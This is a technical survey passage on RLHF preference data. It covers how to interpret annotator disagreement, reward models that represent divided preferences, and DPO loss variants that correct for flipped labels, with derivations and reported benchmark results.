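It isn't obvious that either A or B is the right answer. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Neither rule accounts for how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each of them and gives each of the others 20. The mention brings an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but 80% of the votes go against it. With only two options, the Borda count and majority vote agree on dropping the mention.

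More labels would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also show that the pooled reward does rank responses by average benefit if the differences between people amount to the same kind of random noise on every response. They warn against assuming that strong feelings should always count for more, since a system that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

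### What a split vote might mean

A 3–2 vote could mean that two people made a mistake, that both responses are fine, that the annotators have different values, or that some of them had no opinion until someone asked.

Disagreement is most plausibly error when people can check the answer to a question. OpenAI's researchers, for example, nearly always agreed about summaries they had discussed. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that whether a dissenting label is an error depends on the annotator's role. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", so a label that the researchers would have rejected was wrong by definition. When annotators instead provide evidence about a fact, Condorcet's argument supports taking the majority label. When they serve as a sample of public opinion, their disagreement is what the developer wants to measure.

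Coyne's third role gives annotators the authority to decide, much like a small legislature. Majority rule can then be a fair way to settle a dispute in which nobody was mistaken. Developers seldom tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions listed "helpful, truthful, and harmless" as the criteria for outputs. One annotator could read these as company policy and another as a request for their own opinion, so some of the disagreement comes from the instructions.

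Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a question can have several valid answers. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers collected judgments from 20 Malaysian participants on 107 prompts about local topics, each with three AI responses. Three participants judged each prompt, marking every response as acceptable or not and giving a reason. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants, so training on a single winner would discard other responses that most of them accepted.

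That 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that people had thought about the alternatives. For example, people accepted a second response to a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it weighed moral principle against the risk to a career. But people can accept two responses and still prefer one, so the study is a stronger argument against wide margins than against ranking.

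People's values can also conflict outright. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping ethnic-based privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% wanted equal treatment. Opinion differed between groups in a way that random mistakes would not produce, with 73% of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favouring equal treatment.

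Ghafouri and colleagues argue that all of these readings wrongly assume that every annotator has a preference to report. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Wu's swapped-choice experiment, in which most people failed to object when shown the wrong choice as their own, also supports their argument.

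In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to measurement faults, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. These counts describe only the inconsistent cases, not all ratings. The classification also relies on content, so their finding that people lacked real preferences about greetings and made up preferences about controversial topics comes close to restating the definitions.

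In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the same person sometimes rated equivalent prompts very differently. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in phrasing. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They present this as an effect in the small groups of annotators typical of RLHF, where removing anyone can overturn a close vote. A useful control would remove the same number of annotators at random. The figure also concerns harm ratings of single prompts, not choices between responses, and they leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

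### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response 1 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

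where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides people should get a large $s$. The method needs only ordinary preference labels, with one vote per pair and no record of who cast it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response can detect hidden disagreement. They used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged about half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and hid from the model which criterion each annotator had used. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses and how much from the spread around each one. The conflict between the criteria showed up as a lower share due to differences between responses, which was 0.53 for a model trained on both sets of labels, compared with 0.89 for one trained only on helpfulness and 0.77 for one trained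 only on harmlessness.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range (the first percentile) reduced this to 20.3% for the distributional model above and to 13.4% for one that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. With average scores instead, the two distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did (30.5% and 32.1%), so the benefit came from penalising a wide spread.

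A wide spread doesn't show that people have different values, because careless labels widen it too. The original method also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained it on MultiPref. Its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 66.3% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Their improved version, which uses several votes per pair and distinguishes ties, slight preferences and significant ones, reached 66.4%. It scored 0.615 at identifying contested pairs, meaning that when given one contested pair and one agreed pair, it picks out the contested one 61.5% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. Both beat ordinary reward models, but a developer who used them to remove contested pairs would make many mistakes.

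The spread is hard to learn from comparisons. Fang and colleagues explain that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the data don't determine the scale. Most prompts also have only two responses, so the model has to infer two means and two spreads from one vote share.

Their solution is to add two absolute questions about each response, called anchors, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose a response counts as acceptable above a score of 0 and good above a score of 2. If 84% of people call it acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. The anchors therefore distinguish a dull response from a divisive one with the same mean.

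In the experiments, the anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and each response got one score from each source. These scores contained no direct information about how people differ, but they added a capable model's judgment, which the competing methods lacked and which may explain part of the improvement. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than the 58.2% of the version with anchors from DeepSeek's smaller model. In PPO training, policies trained with anchored rewards kept their gold scores, while the scores of those trained on majority labels or unanchored spreads soon fell. An experiment with anchors from a panel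 of people would show whether the method captures human disagreement.

### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* requires the share of models that prefer a response to match the share of people who do. For example, a model with a weight of 60% might rank three responses A, B, C, and another with a weight of 40% might rank them B, C, A. The developer trains a policy on each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

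The paper proves that the number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set of models is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add one model at a time and train each on the error the earlier ones left. The method needs several votes per pair but no annotator identities.

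Without annotator identities, the models may not correspond to real groups, because different groups can produce the same pairwise votes. For example, if half of the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The response that nobody ranks first is B in the first case and A in the second.

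On all four datasets tested, an ensemble of two to four models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model, but that single model always predicts a unanimous vote. On a pair that splits 63–37, the average majority on MultiPref, its squared error is 0.137. Two models that contradicted each other on every pair would predict 50–50 and have an error of 0.017. The comparison is more demanding on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84%, and the ensemble did better there too. A stricter test would compare the ensemble with a single Bradley–Terry model that predicts probabilities.

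If the dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can look for groups directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. They retrain each model on its own group's labels and repeat. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

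where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. To show why one reward isn't enough, they had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different tastes and trained a single reward model on the pooled labels.

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group was twice the size of the other, the reward model did slightly worse than guessing for the smaller group. With 60 simulated annotators in two equal groups, the grouping procedure put everyone in the right group by the fourth round. The resulting policy beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's, compared with 56.0% and 52.0% when a single reward was trained on equal groups. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of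 about seven percentage points. Real annotators would be harder to sort than simulated ones that follow written instructions.

Protecting the worst-off group is a moral choice, and it ignores how large each group is. Suppose each person in the earlier example gets 2 points for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the max-min policy produces A a third of the time and B otherwise, which gives both groups an average of 1.33 points. It would do the same if the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population. A few careless annotators would have the same influence if the procedure mistook them for a group. Comparisons also don't fix the zero point of each group's reward, so the developer's choice of zero points can determine which group counts as worst off.

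### Telling dissent from error

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct test. Suppose everyone has a stable preference on each pair and reports it wrongly at the same rate, independently each time. Let $S$ be the rate at which people agree with themselves and $A$ the rate at which they agree with each other. The rate $T$ at which their real preferences agree then satisfies

$$2T-1 = \frac{2A-1}{2S-1}.$$

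If annotators agree with each other 65% of the time and with themselves 95% of the time, their real preferences agree on only 67% of pairs, so nearly all the disagreement comes from different preferences. If they instead agree with themselves 70% of the time, their real preferences agree on 87.5% of pairs, and mistakes explain most of the disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% self-agreement. At that rate, two people with identical preferences would agree only 68% of the time, so the paper tests its models only on pairs where people expressed a strong preference. Repeated questions need some delay, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

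Annotators' stated reasons help separate errors from real disagreement on individual pairs. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Weeks later they reviewed the explanations, including their own, and the researchers counted a label as an error if its author no longer accepted the reason for it. In one example, four explanations supported three different labels, and only the two for "neither" still convinced their writers. Other annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its author had rejected, so this test can discard a defensible answer. It is also slow, because each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and another 15 reviewing them. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can write and check the explanations instead.

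A third kind of evidence is whether each annotator's disagreements follow a pattern. A random slip on one pair doesn't help predict an annotator's choices on other pairs, but someone who dislikes long answers will dissent on many pairs. A developer can infer each person's group from half of their labels and check whether it predicts the other half better than the pooled reward does. This would not prove that the group has a defensible view, since people who always pick the longer response without reading it are just as predictable. To judge the view, the developer would need to know the annotators' reasons.

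None of the consistency checks detects people who read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both be perfectly consistent. The remedy is a clearer question, and agreement rose in *Safe RLHF* when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. The checks can't be run on most existing datasets, because the same person rarely rated the same output twice.

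## Loss functions that correct for a known rate of wrong labels

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a developer can't tell which labels are wrong. But an estimate of how many are wrong may be enough to correct for them. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, the developer can account for the errors by changing the loss function instead of the data.

### Three ways to use the flip rate

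Let $d$ be the margin in favour of the response labelled the winner. For a reward model, $d$ is the difference between two scores, and for DPO it is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios. The ordinary loss on the label is $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$. If the label were reversed, the loss would be $\ell(-d)$.

The most direct approach is to put flips into the probability model. The noise-aware likelihood applies the earlier flip formula to the model's own predicted preference and takes the negative logarithm:

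$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big].$$

Label smoothing instead treats each label as a soft label, with a target of $1-\varepsilon$ for the recorded winner and $\varepsilon$ for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d).$$

With DPO's margin, this loss is called conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* credits to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. Wang and colleagues used the same loss to train reward models.

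*Provably Robust DPO* itself proposes a third loss, robust DPO, which aims to cancel the effect of flips on average. Suppose the corrected loss is $a$ when the label points one way and $b$ when it points the other way. For the averages to match the clean losses, $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = \ell(d), \qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\, b = \ell(-d).$$

Solving for $a$ gives the debiased loss:

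$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{deb}}(d) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To check it, let $d$ be the margin in favour of the correct winner. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and backwards with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{deb}}(d) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{deb}}(-d) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(d)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(d).$$

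The terms in $\ell(-d)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The proof does not use the logistic form of $\ell$, so the same correction works for other preference losses.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the correct answer a 90% chance, a margin of 2.20. The table compares the losses on a correct label and on a flipped one. The "pull" is how strongly the label pushes the margin, with positive values pushing it towards the correct answer.

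| | Ordinary | Likelihood | Smoothed | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, correct label | 0.105 | 0.301 | 0.545 | −0.627 |
| Loss, flipped label | 2.303 | 1.347 | 1.863 | 3.035 |
| Average loss at 20% flips | 0.545 | 0.510 | 0.809 | 0.105 |
| Pull, correct label | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| Pull, flipped label | −0.90 | −0.21 | −0.70 | −1.23 |
| Average pull at 20% flips | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

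With clean labels, the ordinary loss would be 0.105 and the pull 0.10. Only the debiased loss reproduces both numbers on average.

### What the corrections do to the margin

For the logistic loss, $\ell(-d) = \ell(d) + d$. Substituting this into the formulas gives a simpler way to compare smoothing with debiasing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \ell(d) + \varepsilon\, d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{deb}} = \ell(d) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, d.$$

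Smoothing penalizes a larger margin, whereas debiasing rewards it. The penalty stops the model from becoming too confident in any single label. At ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance, so training lowers a prediction of 90% toward 80%.

Smoothing can curb overfitting, but flips already make margins too small, and smoothing shrinks them further. On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping labels at that rate, which is why the table's smoothed loss on one correct label (0.545) equals the ordinary loss averaged over 20% flips. Smoothing labels that already contain 20% flips therefore shrinks the margin twice. For a pair on which everyone would agree if nobody made slips, the ordinary loss fits a preference of 80% and the smoothed loss fits 68%.

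The debiased loss removes the bias but varies much more from label to label. In the example, it is 3.66 higher on a flipped label than on a correct one, compared with 2.20 higher for the ordinary loss. At a flip rate of 40%, this difference would be five times that of the ordinary loss.

The debiased loss also has no lower bound. The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, but the bonus grows in proportion to the margin, so the debiased loss falls towards minus infinity as the model becomes more confident in a label. The pull towards the recorded winner never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is a third at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. This does no harm if the model is trained on many similar pairs and has to fit them together, because the flipped labels then pull in the opposite direction. But a network that can memorise individual labels can keep lowering the loss by widening its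 margins on wrong labels as well as right ones, so training needs some other restraint, such as a limit on the number of steps.

The likelihood and the debiased loss weight suspicious labels very differently. The ordinary loss gives a weight of 0.997 to the HH-RLHF label that ranks "That's a tough one" above sensible study advice. With ε = 0.2, the debiased loss raises the weight to 1.33, so correct labels elsewhere have to outweigh it, while the likelihood cuts it to 0.008. However, the likelihood also gives almost no weight to correct labels that the model strongly contradicts, so a model that starts out confidently wrong will improve slowly.

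*Provably Robust DPO* criticises the likelihood loss as biased because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. But if the Bradley–Terry model holds and ε is right, the average likelihood loss is lowest at the correct margins, so with enough data it should recover the same scores as the debiased loss. The paper's experiments do not include the likelihood loss.

Some later papers print the robust DPO formula with a plus sign where the minus sign belongs, which turns the bonus back into a penalty, so the original paper is the safer source for it. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the smoothed loss robust DPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the same wrong sign and also swaps the two weights in conservative DPO. *ROPO* (Liang,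 Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives robust DPO correctly but also swaps the weights in conservative DPO.

Some of these are probably misprints. With the weights swapped and ε set to zero, conservative DPO would train entirely on reversed labels, yet Nishimori and colleagues report a win rate of 84.3% for it in that setting, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 84.5%. The wrong sign in robust DPO is harder to rule out from the results, so their figures for that method should be read with more caution.

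### The guarantee for robust DPO

*Provably Robust DPO* bounds the gap between the true reward of the best policy and that of the trained one. With $n$ labels and a policy that has $k$ adjustable weights, the gap is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is smaller when the reference policy's responses cover the relevant features well, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins that the theorem allows. Flips affect the bound only through the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which multiplies it by 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and by 5 at 40%.

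The bound assumes that clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every label flips independently at the same known rate, below one half. The policy must be log-linear, which roughly means retraining only the last layer of a language model. Its weights and features must be bounded, which rules out the runaway margins described above. The reference policy must also produce responses varied enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For a full neural network, the paper's bound on the weight error has an extra term that does not shrink as labels accumulate.

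The bound can be loose even when the assumptions hold. The slope $\gamma$ falls quickly as margins widen, so allowing margins of up to 5 makes the bound about 38 times larger than it would be for margins near zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the difficulty grows with ε than for estimating how many labels a real project needs.

### Film reviews and chatbot replies

The paper's main experiment uses film reviews from IMDb. A GPT-2 model had to write positive continuations of reviews from their first 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. The table gives the average gold score of the final models' reviews.

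| Training method | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Debiased loss | Ordinary loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The debiased loss brought DPO back to the score it had with clean labels. Smoothing made DPO slightly worse but helped the reward model. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32, as one would expect if about one review in eight were negative and the rest positive.

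The test conditions were close to ideal for the method because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and the filter had removed the closest pairs. The reported spreads are across individual reviews, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the debiased loss moves the policy further from the reference model. Shrunken margins act like a stronger KL penalty, so ordinary DPO with a smaller β might do as well. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same task in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* and found that, with 40% of pairs flipped, lowering β did not bring ordinary DPO up to its performance on the original labels.

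For chatbot replies, the researchers used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels, and used the same value for conservative DPO. A language model then compared each trained model's replies with the replies that annotators had preferred. Relative to the starting model, win rates improved by the following percentages:

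| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 22.20 | 18.34 | 24.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.78 | 39.16 | 51.20 |

As the theory predicts, debiasing performs better than ordinary DPO, and smoothing performs worse. The comparison somewhat favours robust DPO, because the researchers tuned ε only for that method.

### Choosing ε

Estimating ε from disagreement between annotators usually gives too high a value, because ε in robust DPO covers only the flips that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't already explain. If 60% of people prefer one response, 40% of labels will favour the other even if nobody makes a mistake. Anthropic's agreement figures imply that about 24% of labels are wrong if its researchers and crowd workers erred equally often. Much of that may be ordinary variation on close pairs, which may be why a smaller ε worked better on the same company's data.

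Held-out accuracy guided the choice of 0.1, but it misses most of the effect of random flips on the margins. Pairs where nobody could reasonably disagree are more informative, because under random flips no response can win more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the recorded labels. If annotators contradict the obvious choice on these pairs 5% of the time, then $\varepsilon$ is about 5%. This check fails if annotators share a mistake, or if they take more care with easy pairs than with others.

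The cost of a wrong guess is uneven. Suppose a share $q$ of recorded labels favours a response. With enough labels on the pair, the debiased loss fits a preference of

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The likelihood fits the same value as long as that value is between 0 and 1. Suppose a pair has 90% true support, so the correct margin is 2.20, and a developer assumes that ε is 20%.

| Actual flip rate | Observed preference | Fitted preference | Margin, debiased loss | Margin, ordinary loss |
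|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | above 100% | no limit | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 77% | 1.19 | 0.66 |

If the guessed noise rate ε is too low, the correction removes only part of the shrinkage, which is still better than no correction. If ε is too high, the debiased loss keeps widening the margins on clear pairs. Liang and colleagues object that robust DPO tolerates noise only when ε exactly equals the true rate, but this is true only of the exact guarantee.

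### Losses that don't need the rate

Symmetric losses avoid the need to choose ε. A loss is symmetric if its values on opposite margins always add up to the same constant:

$$\ell(d) + \ell(-d) = K.$$

The sigmoid loss, $\ell(d) = \sigma(-d)$, is the simplest example. It equals the probability that the model gives to the recorded loser, and $K$ is 1. If $d$ is the margin in favour of the correct winner, the average loss under random flips is

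$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(d)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon K.$$

Label flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the minimum stays in the same place. In the running example, the sigmoid loss is 0.1 on a correct label and 0.9 on a flipped one, so with 20% of labels flipped it averages 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.26. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε, as long as it is below one half.

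Nishimori and colleagues, who call training with such a loss symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO), extend the argument to unequal flip rates. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. Swapping the two responses and the label together leaves the loss unchanged, so the order doesn't affect training. If the order is random, every pair has an average flip rate of 20% and the proof still holds.

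The result depends on random order, which the paper doesn't list as a condition. If one group of pairs always shows the better response first and another always shows it second, the groups have flip rates of 10% and 30% instead of a shared average. The theorem doesn't cover one of the paper's own examples for a related reason. In that example, an annotator always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. Every label is wrong on the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better, and no change of loss can recover the right order from those labels alone.

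Symmetric losses do not produce calibrated probabilities. With the sigmoid loss, the average loss on a pair is a linear function of the predicted probability, so its minimum lies at one end. The loss therefore pushes the margin up without limit whether 55% or 99% of people prefer a response. The model learns which response is better but not how much better. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the trained policy to achieve a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This is a weak guarantee, since a policy can improve on the reference and still use much of its KL budget on trivial differences.

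They tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is worth more and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With no added flips, the ordinary loss reached 89.8% accuracy and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 66.2% and 80.9%, respectively. Flips at that rate should mostly preserve the ranking, so the ordinary loss's steep drop probably comes from memorising labels over 100 passes through 10,000 pairs. The sigmoid loss resists this because its gradient shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label. This useful property is separate from the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

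The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass. As the share of labels they flipped rose from zero to 40%, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH-RLHF and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. With the sigmoid loss, the win rate fell from 85.8% to 82.1% on HH-RLHF and from 63.3% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. The researchers sampled responses ten times, which measures variation in the answers but not in training.

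### ROPO and Dr. DPO

ROPO (robust preference optimisation) mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the sigmoid loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\ell(d) + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-d).$$

The sigmoid part has $\alpha$ times the weight of the ordinary part, and Liang and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 14$. At that value, the pull is strongest near a margin of zero and falls to about a quarter of its peak when the model firmly contradicts the label. For the study-advice pair, the weight would be 0.26 instead of 0.997. They keep some of the ordinary loss because it makes preferences less extreme, which they suggest may protect minority views.

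ROPO also changes the training data. After each round, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the model writes three new responses to the prompt. ROPO pairs each one with each of the two original responses, making six new pairs, and always treats the original as better. It adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data. The assumption that the original is better becomes less safe as the model improves.

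In tests with Mistral-7B, GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs with reference responses. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 90.6% to 82.7% and ROPO's from 91.1% to 87.7%. On Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6% and ROPO's from 79.0% to 75.8%. Without the added flips, ROPO led DPO by 16 points on the summaries. A lead that large can't be credited to noise resistance without further evidence, because ROPO also trains on new pairs.

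Tests of the separate parts on UltraFeedback give a clearer picture:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. Without added flips, the new loss lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, so a developer with fairly clean labels might not want to use it.

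Wu and colleagues reach a similar loss from another starting point. Their method, Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), replaces the average of the log-probabilities with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(d)^{1/\beta'}\Big],$$

where the average runs over the training pairs. This multiplies each pair's usual pull by a weight proportional to $\sigma(d)^{1/\beta'}$, so a label that the model finds plausible counts for more. In the paper's example, the model gives one label a 90% chance and another 37%. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the plausible label counts double and the other almost vanishes. At the default of $\beta' = 1$ the weights are about 1.4 and 0.6, and as $\beta'$ grows the loss returns to ordinary DPO.

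Dr. DPO reweights the data to best suit the current model, so examples with a high loss get less weight. This is sensible when a high loss indicates a wrong label, but harmful when the label is correct and the model has yet to learn it. Wu and colleagues describe the method as distributionally robust optimisation, from which it takes its name, but that technique gives more weight to the examples a model handles badly, to prepare it for the worst case.

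At its default setting of $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO is also closely related to SymPO. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, so minimising the loss maximises that average. Minimising SymPO's sigmoid loss does the same. Over a whole dataset, the two methods therefore have the same solution, with the same tolerance of random flips and loss of calibration. In practice, the match is approximate because each training step averages over a small batch.

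Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the preference labels, and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the annotators.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
| Robust DPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 |

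Dr. DPO beat DPO by 2.6 points with no added label flips and by 2.9 to 4.1 points with them. Wu and colleagues plausibly take the lead without added flips as a sign that the dataset already contained errors. When compared against the responses that annotators had preferred, Dr. DPO's responses won 56.67% of the time after training on the original labels and 61.65% after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Flipping labels should not improve a model, so differences of about five points in this test may not mean much.

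### When the flip rate differs between pairs

All of these guarantees assume that flips are random, but real errors cluster. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, with 95% of true preferences favouring the better response and 5% of labels flipped, and half are close, with 60% favouring it and 35% flipped. The average flip rate is 20%, so a developer might set ε to 0.2. This corrects too much on the clear pairs, where 90.5% of recorded labels favour the better response. The correction allows for at most 80%, so the debiased loss widens their margins without limit. It corrects too little on the close pairs, where the observed preference is 53% and the fitted margin is 0.20 instead of the correct 0.41.

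In the extreme case where all errors come from logistic noise, the right value of ε is zero, because the ordinary loss already allows for that noise. Correcting for it again would inflate every margin.

Symmetric losses are more robust here, but not completely. If a pair has its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$, its average loss is $(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\ell(d)$ plus a constant. The clear pairs in the example get a weight of 0.9 and the close ones 0.3. A model that can rank every pair correctly will still do so, but one that cannot will favour the clear pairs. Once $\varepsilon_i$ passes one half, as it might for responses with dead links that nobody clicks, the weight turns negative and the model learns the wrong order for that pair. Nishimori and colleagues leave instance-dependent noise to future work.

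Sun and colleagues object to using one rate for all pairs and propose γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d-\gamma_i)$, where the target $\gamma_i$ is higher for pairs that the model already separates widely and lower for ambiguous ones. A penalty keeps the targets from differing too much. They show that this approximates label smoothing with a different ε for each pair. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Qwen2.5-7B model on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%.

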